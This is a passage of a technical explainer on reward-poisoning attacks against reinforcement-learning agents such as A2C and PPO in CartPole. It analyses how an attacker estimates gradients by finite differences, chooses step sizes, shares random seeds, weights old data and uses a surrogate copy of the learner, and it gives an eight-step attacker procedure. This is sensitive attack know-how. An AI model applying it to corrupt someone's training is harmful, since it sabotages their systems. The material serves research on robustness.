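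The printed test for whether the attacker has used up its budget, C, has an off-by-one error. The attacker counts the batches it has changed, c, and stops when c > C. With a budget of 100, c is only equal to C after the hundredth attack, so the attacker changes a 101st batch. The test should be c ≥ C. The project page of Sun and colleagues links to their code, where readers can check how they implemented these lines.

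### Counting the updates

One direct gradient for d inputs takes d perturbed updates and one baseline update. An MNIST image therefore takes 784 perturbed updates, and a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph) takes 3,072. Yang and colleagues point out that the computation required also grows with the complexity of the network.

The method must also test an image classifier on the normal images after each update. With the usual group of 100, one round on an MNIST image requires 78,500 evaluations of normal images, and one round on a CIFAR-10 image requires 307,300. Yang and colleagues also tried a group of 1,000, which requires ten times as many.

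For rewards, d is the number of rewards in a batch. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, A2C collected data from 16 copies of the environment at once and updated after five steps in each, so a batch held 80 rewards and one gradient took 81 updates. The learner trained for 80,000 steps, or 1,000 batches, so computing a gradient for every batch would take 81,000 updates, compared with the learner's own 1,000.

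Running several rounds on each batch multiplies the number of updates again. If the rerun at the end of each round also serves as the baseline for the next, m rounds take 1 + m(d + 1) updates. Ten rounds on a batch of 80 rewards take 811 updates, or 811,000 over all of A2C's training.

A small attack budget does not reduce this work much, because Sun and colleagues use the calculation to decide which batches to attack. For each new batch, their attacker works out the poisoned rewards, predicts how far they would move the learner's policy, and compares this prediction with those for earlier batches. It attacks only if the predicted movement ranks high enough, given how much of the budget and how many batches remain. An attacker who may change only 100 of 1,000 batches therefore has to do the calculation for every batch until the budget runs out. A simpler attack in the same paper chooses batches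 at random, so it needs the calculation only for the batches it changes.

In CartPole, the number of updates needed for each gradient also depends on how well the learner is doing, since a better policy keeps the pole up longer and so produces longer batches. A 40-step episode takes 41 updates per gradient, while a 200-step episode takes 201. A successful attack keeps episodes short, so later attacks need less computation. Changing states instead of rewards would take about four times as much computation, because each CartPole state consists of four numbers.

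These totals count updates, and a single update can take a lot of computation. With the PPO settings of Zheng and colleagues, one direct gradient would take 2,049 updates of 640 optimiser steps each, or about 1.3 million steps. The perturbed updates do not depend on one another, so an attacker with enough processors can run them all at the same time, though the total computation stays the same.

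## Choosing the step size: bias against variance

The attacker must choose Δ, the amount that each perturbed update adds to a reward. A larger Δ lowers the variance of the estimate, because it produces a larger change in performance, which random differences between runs are less likely to hide. It also raises the bias, because performance may curve between r and r + Δ, and the measured slope then differs from the slope at r. *An Efficient Finite Difference Approximation via a Double Sample-Recycling Approach* (2024) states the usual criterion, which is to choose the step that minimises the mean squared error.

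Below, η(r) is performance as a function of one reward with the others held fixed, and η′, η″ and η‴ are its first three derivatives.

### Bias from curvature

A Taylor expansion gives the performance after the perturbed update:

η(r + Δ) = η(r) + Δη′ + Δ²η″/2 + Δ³η‴/6 + …

Subtracting η(r) and dividing by Δ gives the forward difference:

[η(r + Δ) − η(r)] / Δ = η′ + Δη″/2 + …

The bias is therefore about Δη″/2. A central difference uses a point on each side of r. The even terms of the two expansions are equal, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

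[η(r + Δ) − η(r − Δ)] / 2Δ = η′ + Δ²η‴/6 + …

Halving Δ halves the bias of a forward difference but divides the bias of a central one by four.

In the two-action case, η = σ(r1 − r2). At r = (1, 0), the second and third derivatives of η with respect to r1 are −0.0909 and −0.0353. With Δ = 0.1, the formulas give a bias of −0.0045 for the forward difference and −0.00006 for the central one. The actual errors are −0.0046 and −0.00006.

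### Noise and the best step

Without noise, the attacker could make Δ tiny and ignore the bias. Suppose instead that each measurement of performance has an independent random error with mean zero and variance s², and that the attacker repeats the whole difference n times and averages. Each forward difference contains two errors, divided by Δ, so the variance of the average is 2s²/(nΔ²). Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error:

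MSE = Δ²η″²/4 + 2s²/(nΔ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives the best step:

Δ⁴ = 8s²/(nη″²).

At this step size, the squared bias and the variance are equal, and the mean squared error is √2·s·|η″|/√n. Because this falls only as n^(−1/2), halving its square root, the typical error, takes 16 times as many runs.

A central difference divides two errors by 2Δ, so its variance is s²/(2nΔ²). The same calculation gives

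Δ⁶ = 9s²/(nη‴²),

and a mean squared error that falls as n^(−2/3). Halving the typical error then takes 8 times as many runs.

For the two-action case with s = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| Repetitions | Forward: best Δ | Forward: typical error | Central: best Δ | Central: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.113 | 2.04 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.44 | 0.002 |

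With a single repetition, the best step is larger than either reward. The Taylor formula is still usable at that distance. At Δ = 1.76 it predicts a bias of −0.080 for the forward difference, and the actual bias is −0.078. Large steps are also common in other fields with noisy simulations. *Estimating the Greeks*, course notes on the sensitivity of option prices, cites an example in which the best step is about 4 for a share priced at 100.

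The step of 0.1 used so far would be a poor choice here. With one repetition, the estimate's standard deviation is 1.41, seven times the slope. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate has the wrong sign 45% of the time. That falls to 7% for a forward difference at Δ = 1.76 and to almost never for a central difference at Δ = 2.04. A step of 0.1 would become the best forward step only with about 97,000 repetitions.

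An attacker who uses only the sign of each slope, as Yang and colleagues do, can take even larger steps. Dividing by Δ doesn't affect the sign, so the attacker only needs the change in performance to stand out from the noise. Bias does no harm unless performance changes direction between the points.

Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, derive the same formulas for one repetition and allow the curvature to vary. They prove that with a step based on the largest |η″| in the interval, the mean squared error is at most its smallest possible value times the ratio of the largest to the smallest |η″|.

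The attacker knows neither s nor η″ in advance, but rough guesses are good enough. If the curvature is constant and the step is α times the best one, the mean squared error is (α² + 1/α²)/2 times its minimum. A step twice too large or too small raises the typical error by 46%, and a step ten times off raises it sevenfold. Moré and Wild tried steps 100 times too large and 100 times too small on 100 noisy quadratic functions, and the estimates generally lost two correct digits. They prefer a step that is too large to one that is too small, because the squared error then varies less from one attempt to the next. That preference is less safe for a learner whose update has thresholds, since a larger step can cross more of them.

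### Sharing the baseline

A forward difference subtracts the same baseline from every perturbed run. If that baseline is too high by chance, every slope in the gradient is too low by the same amount, and this error makes the attacker shift all the rewards in a common direction.

The remedy is to run the baseline more often than each perturbed update. With n runs of each of the d perturbed updates and m runs of the baseline, each slope has variance (s²/Δ²)(1/n + 1/m), and the total number of runs is dn + m. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when m = n√d. For A2C's batch of 80 rewards, this means about nine baseline runs for every run of each perturbed update. Compared with a single baseline run, the eight extra baseline runs add 10% to the computation and cut the variance by 44%.

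Central differences take 2d runs instead of d + 1 because they don't share a baseline. But when the noise is independent, they give slopes with lower variance for the same total number of runs. With B runs in total and the same Δ, the variance of each slope is ds²/(BΔ²) for central differences and (√d + 1)²s²/(BΔ²) for forward differences with the best division of runs. For 80 rewards, the factors multiplying s²/(BΔ²) are 80 and about 99. Central differences also have less bias. Forward differences are still useful if the attacker can do only one run per reward.

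### Shared random seeds

These formulas assume that the noise in the two runs is independent. Most of it comes from a random number generator, however, and the attacker can start the generator from the same seed in both runs. The variance of the difference between two outcomes X and Y is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y).

Independent runs have zero covariance. If the runs share random seeds, a seed that gives a good result by luck without the perturbation probably also gives one with it, so the covariance is positive and the variance of the difference falls. The expected difference stays the same because sharing seeds doesn't change the distribution of each individual run.

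Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, show how much common random numbers help as Δ shrinks. With independent runs, the variance of the difference need not shrink, so the variance of the slope grows as 1/Δ². With common random numbers, the variance of the difference goes to zero if each run's outcome is continuous at r with probability one and the size of the outcomes meets a mild condition, but the result gives no rate. If each outcome is also Lipschitz continuous, meaning its steepness is at most some limit K, the variance of the difference shrinks as Δ².

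To derive the last result, suppose a run's outcome changes by at most KΔ when the reward changes by Δ. Its estimated slope then lies between −K and K for every Δ, so the variance of the slope is at most the average of K² over runs. In one example, random noise z shifts the gap between the two rewards before the smooth two-action learner updates, so that one run's performance is σ(r1 − r2 + z). The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so with shared seeds each estimated slope lies between 0 and 0.25, and the variance is at most 0.016. With a hundred seeds, the standard error is at most 0.0125, however small Δ is.

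With smooth outcomes, the attacker can therefore shrink Δ until the bias is negligible, and the mean squared error falls as 1/n. *On the Convergence Rates of IPA and FDC Derivative Estimators* proves this rate for one-sided and two-sided differences, provided that Δ shrinks fast enough as n grows. It also finds that their mean squared error is typically almost the same as that of infinitesimal perturbation analysis, which differentiates each simulated run exactly.

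Outcomes that can jump are in between. A run may be continuous at r and still have a jump somewhere between r and r + Δ. Suppose that this happens with probability cΔ for small Δ, and that the jump has size J. The squared difference then averages about cJ²Δ, and dividing by Δ² gives a variance of cJ²/Δ for the slope. The mean squared error of a forward difference becomes

MSE = Δ²η″²/4 + cJ²/(nΔ),

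which is smallest when Δ³ = 2cJ²/(nη″²). At that step it falls as n^(−2/3). For a central difference the interval is twice as long, so a jump is twice as likely, but the divisor is also twice as large, and the variance is cJ²/(2Δ). Combined with the smaller bias, this gives an error that falls as n^(−4/5).

The greedy learner with Gumbel noise on its rewards is an example. Each run picks action 1 or action 2, so its performance is 1 or 0. With shared noise and a step of Δ = 0.1, adding Δ to r1 switches the choice in 1.9% of runs. The estimated slope is 10 in those runs and 0 in the others, so its variance is 1.9. Independent noise would give a variance of 38. At Δ = 0.01, the variance is about 20 with shared noise and 3,900 with independent noise. Sharing the noise therefore reduces the variance by a larger factor when the step is smaller, but the variance still grows as the step shrinks.

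The table shows how the best step and the mean squared error depend on n, leaving out constant factors.

| Noise in the two runs | Forward: best Δ | Forward: MSE | Central: best Δ | Central: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/6) | n^(−2/3) |
| Shared seeds, outcomes can jump | n^(−1/3) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/5) | n^(−4/5) |
| Shared seeds, smooth outcomes | n^(−1/2) or smaller | n^(−1) | n^(−1/4) or smaller | n^(−1) |

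Sharing random numbers also helps attackers who follow the estimated gradient for many rounds. According to *Simulation-Based Optimization with Stochastic Approximation Using Common Random Numbers*, it can improve the best convergence rate of a finite-difference optimiser from k^(−1/3) to k^(−1/2), where k is the number of iterations. Dai (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Finite Difference Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, obtains k^(−2/5) in general and k^(−1/2) in Monte Carlo settings by controlling how the differences are computed.

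### Keeping the random numbers matched

Setting the same seed at the start of both runs may not keep their random numbers matched. If a perturbed PPO update stops one pass early, it draws one fewer shuffle, and every later random number is then used for a different purpose in the two runs. Glasserman and Yao's analysis supports the common advice to keep a separate stream of random numbers for each kind of event. In a learner, shuffling the batch and sampling actions would each have their own stream. Glasserman and Yao also recommend methods that use a fixed number of random numbers for each draw. To choose between two actions, the program can draw one number u between 0 and 1 and pick action 1 if u is less than the probability of action 1.

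How the attacker measures performance determines whether the outcomes jump. If the attacker had a simulator and played new episodes, a slight change in an action's probability would occasionally switch an action from left to right and change the rest of the episode. The variance of the estimated slope would then grow as 1/Δ, even with perfectly matched seeds. An estimate that reweights the actions in an existing batch changes smoothly with the policy, so only jumps in the learner's update remain. For PPO with early stopping switched off, these are mostly tiny and occur at the clipping limits. The variance then has the form (V + C/Δ)/n, where V comes from smooth variation and C from the jumps. With a small C, the jumps matter only when Δ is below about C/V.

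The attacker should use the same seed for both runs in a pair and a new seed for each repetition. Repeating a seed gives the same result every time, so it measures only the slope for that seed. The attacker needs the average over seeds because they usually can't predict the learner's shuffle. An attacker who knows the state of the learner's random number generator needs only that one seed.

### When the learner finds an exact maximum

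For the greedy two-action learner without noise, every run gives the same result, so no averaging is needed. But the estimate depends on the size and direction of the step. At r = (1, 0), adding 0.1 to r1 leaves the choice unchanged, so the estimated slope is 0. Adding −1.25 lowers r1 to −0.25, below r2, so the learner switches to action 2. Performance falls from 1 to 0, and the estimate is (0 − 1)/(−1.25) = 0.8. In general, a step Δ above −1 gives an estimate of 0, and a step below −1 gives 1/|Δ|.

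The small step gives the true derivative but misses the drop, which the large step detects. The large step's estimate, 0.8, is the exact derivative of a smoothed version of the learner's performance. For any function, a forward difference with step Δ equals the derivative of the function's average over a random shift chosen uniformly between 0 and Δ. If we shift r1 by a uniformly random amount between −1.25 and 0, the greedy learner picks action 1 with probability 0.8, and that probability rises by 0.8 per unit of r1.

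Averaging over random batches also produces a slope. Suppose the honest gap between the two recorded rewards varies from batch to batch and is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A small increase in r1 in every batch then raises average performance at a rate of 0.24, the density of the gap at zero. An attacker designing one rule for many batches can use this slope, but the attacks of Sun and colleagues change one known batch at a time, and that batch has a single fixed gap.

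For a known batch, the attacker can add artificial noise to the rewards in the imitated update. With Gumbel noise, the average slope is 0.197 at scale 1, 0.210 at scale 0.5, 0.071 at scale 0.25 and 0.0005 at scale 0.1. The noise has to be about as large as the distance to the threshold, which the attacker doesn't know beforehand. If the noise is too large, the attacker measures the slope of a problem that no longer resembles the real one.

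Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2021), in *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, face a similar trade-off with exact optimisers. They estimate how well a decision that an optimiser chose using noisy estimates will perform on new data. Their correction uses an approximate gradient whose accuracy depends on a parameter h. As h shrinks, the bias of their estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to h, while its variance grows roughly as 1/h. Their bias result assumes approximately Gaussian noise in the data, so here too the noise provides the smoothness that the optimiser lacks.

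### Rounding error

Even with matched seeds, computer arithmetic sets a lower limit on Δ. Deep learning programs commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The next such number after 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so adding 10⁻⁸ to a reward of 1 leaves it unchanged, and the estimated slope is 0.

Rounding also affects somewhat larger steps. Adding 10⁻⁶ to a reward of 1 increases it by only 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, so dividing by 10⁻⁶ makes the slope 4.6% too small. The attacker can avoid this error by subtracting the stored original reward from the stored perturbed one and dividing by that difference.

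Rounding in the measured performance is more serious. If each measurement can be wrong by up to e, the error of a forward difference is at most about

|η″|Δ/2 + 2e/Δ,

which is smallest at Δ = 2√(e/|η″|). A performance of 0.73 in 32-bit arithmetic has a rounding error of up to 3 × 10⁻⁸. In the two-action case, the best step is then about 0.001 and the error of the slope is at most about 0.0001. Larger performance values have larger rounding errors. In CartPole, a performance of 200 steps can be off by 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, so with Δ = 0.001 the slope can be off by 0.015, and with Δ = 0.1 by only 0.00015.

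Those figures cover one rounding at the end, but an update involves many successive roundings. Moré and Wild give a simple example in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 digits. They take 30 successive square roots of a number and then square the result 31 times, which should give the square of the original number. The computed function has noise of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two billion times the precision of the arithmetic. A popular rule sets the step to the square root of the machine precision, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. For this function, that step is so small that the two computed values are equal and the estimated derivative is 0.

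### Measuring the noise in a real update

The largest source of randomness in a PPO update is often the order of the minibatches, since each optimiser step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. A white-box attacker restores the learner's own parameters before each run, so the initial parameters add no noise. They do add noise for a black-box attacker, whose stand-in policy depends on its random starting point, and in any experiment that retrains the learner from scratch.

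Hardware causes variation that seeds do not control. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions may differ between runs. Since each addition rounds its result, a different order can change the last digits. Several hundred optimiser steps can amplify this change enough to move a sample across a clipping limit. Slides by Moré list such parallel algorithms as a source of noise in computed functions, along with changes of computer, software library and operating system.

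The attacker can measure the random part by rerunning the update on the same rewards with different seeds. Running it twice with the same seed isolates the hardware noise. Neither test detects the many small jumps that remain when both the seed and the hardware's behavior are fixed. Moré and Wild's *Estimating Computational Noise* (2010) presents ECnoise, a method that can estimate the noise in such deterministic calculations.

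ECnoise evaluates the function at closely spaced points and takes differences between neighbours, then differences of those differences. A few rounds remove nearly all of a smooth function but leave the noise. The second difference, f(r) − 2f(r + δ) + f(r + 2δ), removes any straight line and multiplies the noise variance s² by 6, so its average square divided by 6 estimates s². After k rounds, the estimate is the average square times (k!)²/(2k)!. ECnoise typically needs six to eight evaluations. Moré and Wild also tested noise estimates of this kind on an iterative equation solver that stops once its error is small enough, much like PPO with early stopping. The resulting step sizes worked well for most of the problems, although the solver's noise was not random.

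### Finding the step without knowing the curvature

Once the attacker has measured the noise, they need only η″ to choose the step size. Moré and Wild estimate it from the second difference η(r + h) − 2η(r) + η(r − h), divided by h². They accept the estimate if the second difference is at least 100 times the noise and the performance values differ by no more than 10%. Otherwise they try once more with a different h. If the second estimate also fails the test, they accept it only if it roughly agrees with the first. The procedure found no reliable estimate for 16 of 116 test problems, mostly the noisiest.

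Noise of this size would also cause problems for the procedure here. After 10,000 repetitions with s = 0.1, the averaged noise in the two-action case is 0.001. The second difference is about 0.003 at the first step the procedure tries and about 0.01 at the second, which is about 3 and 10 times the noise instead of 100 times.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, avoid estimating η″ separately. They also point out that the 10% condition depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding a fixed bonus of 100 to every episode would make the performance values look closer together without changing any slope. Their own method assumes a bound e on the error of each measurement and tests a candidate step with the ratio

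R = |η(r + 4Δ) − 4η(r + Δ) + 3η(r)| / 8e.

The constant and linear terms of the Taylor expansion cancel, leaving 6η″Δ² in the numerator. The method accepts a step when R is between 1.5 and 6. The step is too small if R is lower, because noise dominates, and too large if R is higher, because curvature dominates. The method multiplies or divides Δ by 4 until it has found one step that is too small and one that is too large, and from then on it tries the midpoint between them. The forward difference for the accepted step needs no extra measurements, since the test has already measured both values.

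In the two-action case with e = 0.001, the search starts at Δ = 0.037, where R is 0.09. The next candidate is 0.146, where R is 1.52 before noise. This is just inside the accepted range, so the search stops there unless noise pushes R below 1.5. In that case it tries 0.584, where R is 20, then 0.365, where R is 9.0, and stops at 0.256, where R is 4.6. Both 0.146 and 0.256 are well within a factor of 2 of 0.21, the best step for the worst-case error.

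Overestimating the noise makes the chosen step too large. Underestimating it is worse, because the step is then too small and the search may never finish. If η″ is close to zero, the step keeps growing until the search reaches its limit of 20 attempts. Shi and colleagues regard this as harmless because the estimate has no bias when the function has no curvature, but they also note that too large a starting step can miss the function's local shape. One of their test functions is nearly flat at the point of interest and rises steeply further away, so a formula based only on the local curvature would choose a very large step. A learner that already picks one action almost every time has a similarly flat η.

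### A procedure for choosing Δ

An attacker can combine these results as follows:

1. Give each source of randomness its own stream and run the unchanged update twice with the same seeds. If the results differ, switch on deterministic hardware settings where they exist, and treat any remaining difference as independent noise.
2. Pick a few rewards from different parts of the batch. Start with Δ equal to the attack power, so that the test covers changes of a realistic size.
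3. For each of these rewards, compute the difference in performance for about 20 seeds, using the same seed within each pair of runs. Repeat with a quarter of the step.
4. Compare the standard deviations of the two sets of differences. If the smaller step divides the standard deviation by about 4, the outcomes are smooth. If it divides it by about 2, jumps dominate. If the standard deviation hardly changes, the noise is effectively independent, and the seeds may not be matched properly.
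5. For smooth outcomes, use forward differences, which need about half as many updates per seed as central ones. Reduce Δ until the bias is well below the standard error, but stay well above the limit set by rounding.
6. For jumps or independent noise, use central differences if there are enough runs for them. Choose Δ from the formula for that kind of noise, or use the ratio test of Shi and colleagues, with three standard errors as the bound on the noise.
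7. Recompute a few slopes with half and twice the chosen Δ. If the estimates differ by more than the noise explains, look at how they change. Under curvature, halving the step halves the error of a forward difference. A single jump between the two points adds J/Δ to the slope, so halving the step either doubles that error or removes it.
8. Use the same Δ for the remaining rewards and for later batches, and repeat the test when the policy has changed substantially. If the learner's update is an exact maximum and every small step gives 0, add noise to the rewards or try steps as large as the attack allows.

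## Errors that no step size removes

A well-chosen step size Δ gives an accurate slope of the number the attacker computes after each rerun, but changing Δ does not reduce errors from other sources. In an untargeted attack, that number is only an estimate of performance, based on episodes the old policy played. The rerun may also differ from the learner's real update, and it predicts only the next policy.

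### Judging a new policy by old data

Importance weighting lets the attacker estimate how a new policy would do from episodes played by the old one. It gives a recorded episode more weight if the new policy would be more likely to produce it. The weight is the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment responds to actions in the same way under both policies, so its unknown probabilities cancel. What remains is the product, over all steps, of the ratios

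w_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t).

Multiplying each episode's total reward by its weight and averaging gives the right answer on average, but the weight is a product of many ratios and so varies a great deal. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one picks the first with probability 0.55. Each ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the product is 0.70 over 40 steps and 2.5 over 200.

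Sun and colleagues warn about this variance when a batch holds few episodes, and their PPO learner had only one per batch. Their Algorithm 3 therefore weights each action separately:

η̂ = (1/n) · (sum of w_t · (G_t − V(s_t)) over the n steps in the batch).

Here G_t is the discounted sum of the true rewards from step t onwards, and V(s_t) is the attacker's estimate of what the old policy earns on average from state s_t. The attacker trains a separate neural network to produce V, which Sun and colleagues call the adversarial critic. The learner may have a similar network, but that network is trained on poisoned rewards. The attacker can train its own on the true rewards because it sees them before changing them.

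If the new policy equals the old one, every ratio is 1 and η̂ is close to zero. The formula therefore estimates how much better or worse the new policy is than the old one, per step, rather than the new policy's total reward. Subtracting V reduces the noise. It does not bias the slopes, because the ratios average 1 in every state and V does not depend on the new policy. In CartPole every G_t is positive, so without V the attacker could lower the estimate by making the recorded actions less probable, whether they were good or bad. Subtracting V means the attacker has to make better-than-expected actions less probable and worse-than-expected ones more probable.

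Weighting actions separately has a cost, which is bias. It corrects for the new policy's choice in each state but not for how often the new policy reaches that state. Take an episode with two choices, left or right, that pays 1 only if the learner goes right both times. If it goes right with probability p each time, its performance is p². The old policy has p = 0.5 and a performance of 0.25. With unlimited data and an exact V, the action-by-action estimate of the new performance is

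0.25 + (p − 0.5),

which misses the fact that a learner more likely to go right also reaches the rewarding second choice more often. At p = 0.6 the estimate is 0.35 instead of 0.36, and its slope is 1 instead of 1.2. At p = 0.9 the slope is still 1, but the true slope is 1.8.

The slope is exact at the old policy and gets worse as the update moves away from it, so this bias matters least for learners that take small steps. In a proof about the damage an attack can do, Sun and colleagues use a general bound on the error in performance:

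4δ²γ·A / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the largest change in the policy in any state, γ the discount factor and A the size of the largest advantage. The bound falls by a factor of four when δ halves, but it is loose. With γ = 0.99 and action probabilities that change by only one percentage point, it allows an error of about four times the largest advantage.

### A precise slope of a poor estimate

Every rerun estimates performance with the same episodes and the same V. A lucky or unlucky episode affects the baseline and perturbed estimates almost equally, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. As with shared random seeds, this makes the slope of η̂ precise. But η̂ can still be a poor estimate of η, and rerunning the update with new seeds will not reveal this error because the batch stays the same.

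The estimated slope can even have the wrong sign, as a change to the two-action case shows. Suppose action 1 always gives a reward of 1, as before, but action 2 gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. In half of all batches with one sample of each action, the recorded rewards are still (1, 0). The attacker's estimate of performance is then p, the updated probability of action 1, apart from a constant. Its slope in r1 is 0.1966 with every seed. True performance is 1.5 − 0.5p, which has a slope of −0.098. The attack worked out earlier, which lowers p from 0.731 to 0.672, would raise true performance from 1.134 to 1.164, because it partly reverses the preference for the worse action that the learner acquired from the batch.

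More episodes per batch reduce this error, but the learner determines how much data it collects. The critic V can also introduce errors, because Algorithm 3 fits it to the same returns G_t that the formula then compares with it. If the batch is one episode in which no state repeats, a large enough network could fit every return exactly. Each G_t − V(s_t) would then be zero, and so would every slope. An implementation avoids this by training V only a little on each batch, so that it keeps what it learned from earlier batches.

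A2C's five-step stretches of data usually end in the middle of an episode. G_t, as printed, adds up rewards only to the end of the recorded data, so a move that makes the pole fall ten steps later would look as good as one that keeps it up. Adding the discounted V of the last recorded state would fill in the missing rewards, as far as V is accurate.

A targeted attacker does not need η̂, but if it compares the predicted policy with the target only on states in the batch, it learns little about how the policy will act in other states.

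### Keeping poisoned rewards out of the performance estimate

The attacker must change the rewards in the update but not those in the performance estimate, and the chain rule shows why. Write h(θ_new, r) for a performance estimate that wrongly uses the changed rewards as well. Its derivative is

dh/dr_i = (∂h/∂θ_new) · (∂θ_new/∂r_i) + ∂h/∂r_i.

The product is the effect the attacker wants to measure, which is how the reward changes the policy and so its performance. The last term is spurious because it comes only from counting the reward in the sum, so raising the reward would raise the sum even if the learner ignored it.

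This spurious term can easily be the larger one. For a single 40-step episode with γ = 0.99 and ratios near 1, it equals

(1 + γ + … + γ^(t−1)) / 40

for the reward at step t, because r_t counts towards G_t and every earlier return. It rises from 0.025 for the first reward to 0.83 for the last. The real effect shrinks with the learner's learning rate, but the spurious one does not. An attacker who made this mistake would lower all 40 rewards, the later ones most, and would spend most of the attack power on changes that need not harm the policy. A smaller Δ would not help, since the term is a true derivative of the wrong quantity.

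Although the subroutine in Algorithm 3 takes only one list of rewards, other details suggest that Sun and colleagues intended the estimate to use the true rewards. The performance sum runs over the episodes in the stored batch, and the attacker replaces the rewards in that batch only after finishing the calculation. A quick way to test their released code, or any other implementation, is to compute the direct gradient with the learner's learning rate set to zero. The policy cannot change, so every slope should be zero. If the slopes are positive and grow towards the end of each episode, poisoned rewards have entered the performance term.

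### When the copy differs from the learner

A white-box attacker copies the learner's parameters before each batch, so an error in one prediction does not carry over to the next. A black-box attacker has only its stand-in policy, and any difference between it and the learner's policy can persist or grow.

The copy has to train on the rewards that the learner actually received. Algorithm 2, the paper's summary of the whole attack, reverses this. It moves the copy to the policy that honest rewards would have produced after the attacker sends poisoned rewards, and to the poisoned policy after the attacker sends honest ones. In the two-action case, one attack would leave the copy choosing action 1 with probability 0.731, while the learner chooses it with probability 0.672. The paper's text and appendix describe the procedure correctly.

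Even then the copy usually starts from different random weights, and PPO may shuffle its batches in a different order. The copy also learns from actions that it did not choose. Suppose the learner picks action 1 with probability p, the copy would pick it with probability q, and both actions pay c. With vanilla policy gradient, the copy's average step is proportional to

c · [p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = c · (p − q).

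The copy moves towards the learner if c is positive, because the learner's most frequent action is rewarded most often, and away from it if c is negative. The copy is therefore likely to track a vanilla policy gradient learner better in CartPole, where rewards are positive, than in a task that gives a negative reward at every step. Learners such as A2C and PPO first subtract an estimate of the expected reward, which removes most of this effect, so an initial gap between the copy and the learner can last.

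*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that closely resembles this arrangement. An active learner interacts with the environment, while a passive one starts from different weights and trains on the same batches in the same order. In a second design, the "forked tandem", the two start from identical weights partway through training, so different starting weights can't explain any gap between them. From then on, the active learner only produces data, and the passive one trains on it. An attacker could run the first design on a practice learner to measure how fast a copy drifts. The attacker would compare the slopes that the two policies give for the same batch, since two policies can earn similar rewards and still respond differently to a change in the data.

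A poor copy can still give useful slopes. Suppose the learner is at p = 0.5 and the copy is at 0.8. For a batch with one sample of each action and rewards (1, 0), the copy's slopes are in the ratio 0.2 to −0.8, while the learner's are in the ratio 1 to −1. An attacker who follows the copy's slopes and can move the rewards a distance of at most 0.2 would change them to about (0.951, 0.194), which lowers the learner's performance from 0.731 to 0.681. The best attack within that limit lowers it to 0.672, so the attack based on the copy does about 85% of the possible damage. Sun and colleagues rely on this kind of transfer, citing earlier black-box attacks in which changes designed for one model also worked on another.

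The case with two actions and one parameter is easy because the signs of ∂θ_new/∂r are always right. The signs can be wrong in a neural network, because a change meant for one state also alters the policy in others.

The copy also affects the performance estimate. The black-box attacker does not know the learner's action probabilities, so it has to use the copy's in the denominator of w_t. With the copy at 0.8 and true rewards of 1 and 0.3, the weighted estimate without V is

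0.625·q' + 0.75·(1 − q'),

where q' is the copy's probability of action 1 after the update. The estimate falls as q' rises, although action 1 is better. The copy considers action 2 rare, so the attacker gives too much weight to the one time it appears. Subtracting V = 0.65, the average reward under the learner's policy, changes the estimate to 0.219·q' − 0.875·(1 − q'), which rises with q' as it should. The attacker's critic can therefore correct the sign of the slope as well as reduce noise, though the size of the slope is still wrong.

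### Looking only one update ahead

An attacker with perfect estimates and a perfect copy would still know only how a change affects the next policy. Sun and colleagues pose the full problem as minimising a weighted sum of the attacker's losses over all remaining updates, but their greedy attack minimises only the loss for the next update.

Sun and colleagues prove in their Proposition 6 that greedy changes always stay within the attack's limits. The proof goes batch by batch. The first change stays within ε of the honest rewards. That change determines the next policy and the honest rewards it collects, the second change stays within ε of those rewards, and so on. The proof assumes that the attacker may change every batch, so it concerns attack power and not the attack budget. When the environment or the policy is random, they require only that each change stay within the limit with a chosen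 probability.

Proposition 7 gives a condition that the greedy attack must meet to be optimal. It compares how a change to the training rewards affects the next policy's performance with how it affects all later performance. A change made now alters the starting parameters of every later update and the rewards that later policies collect. As printed, the proposition requires the two effects, each expressed as a list of slopes, to be equal, but the proof shows only that the lists must be proportional.

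The greedy attack can be optimal only if the slopes for later performance are proportional to those for the next performance. Suppose the slopes for two rewards are (0.2, −0.2) on the next performance and (0.1, −0.1) on later performance. Lowering the first reward and raising the second by the same amount is then the best way to reduce both, so the greedy attack is optimal. If the later slopes are (0.2, 0.2) instead, the total is (0.4, 0). The best attack then puts the whole change into the first reward, and the greedy attack achieves only 71% of the possible reduction. Proportionality does not guarantee that the greedy attack is optimal, however. Later slopes of (−0.3, 0.3) are also proportional to the present ones, with a negative factor, but the greedy attack then lowers the next performance and raises the total.

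The proposition also assumes that the learner's update is differentiable and that rewards change smoothly with the parameters of a deterministic policy. In CartPole, a deterministic policy switches abruptly between left and right, so its rewards jump. The learners in the experiments sample their actions from a policy, which the proposition does not cover. The proposition gives a condition under which looking one update ahead is enough, but an attacker cannot check it during training because the later slopes depend on future data.

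Sun and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chain of states. In state s1, action a1 gives a smaller reward than action a0, so an attacker who looks only at immediate rewards would push the learner towards a1. But a1 eventually leads to state s10, where the learner can get far more reward. Sun's *Towards Robust and Adaptable Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the example with rewards of 0 and 1 along the chain and 1,000 at its end.

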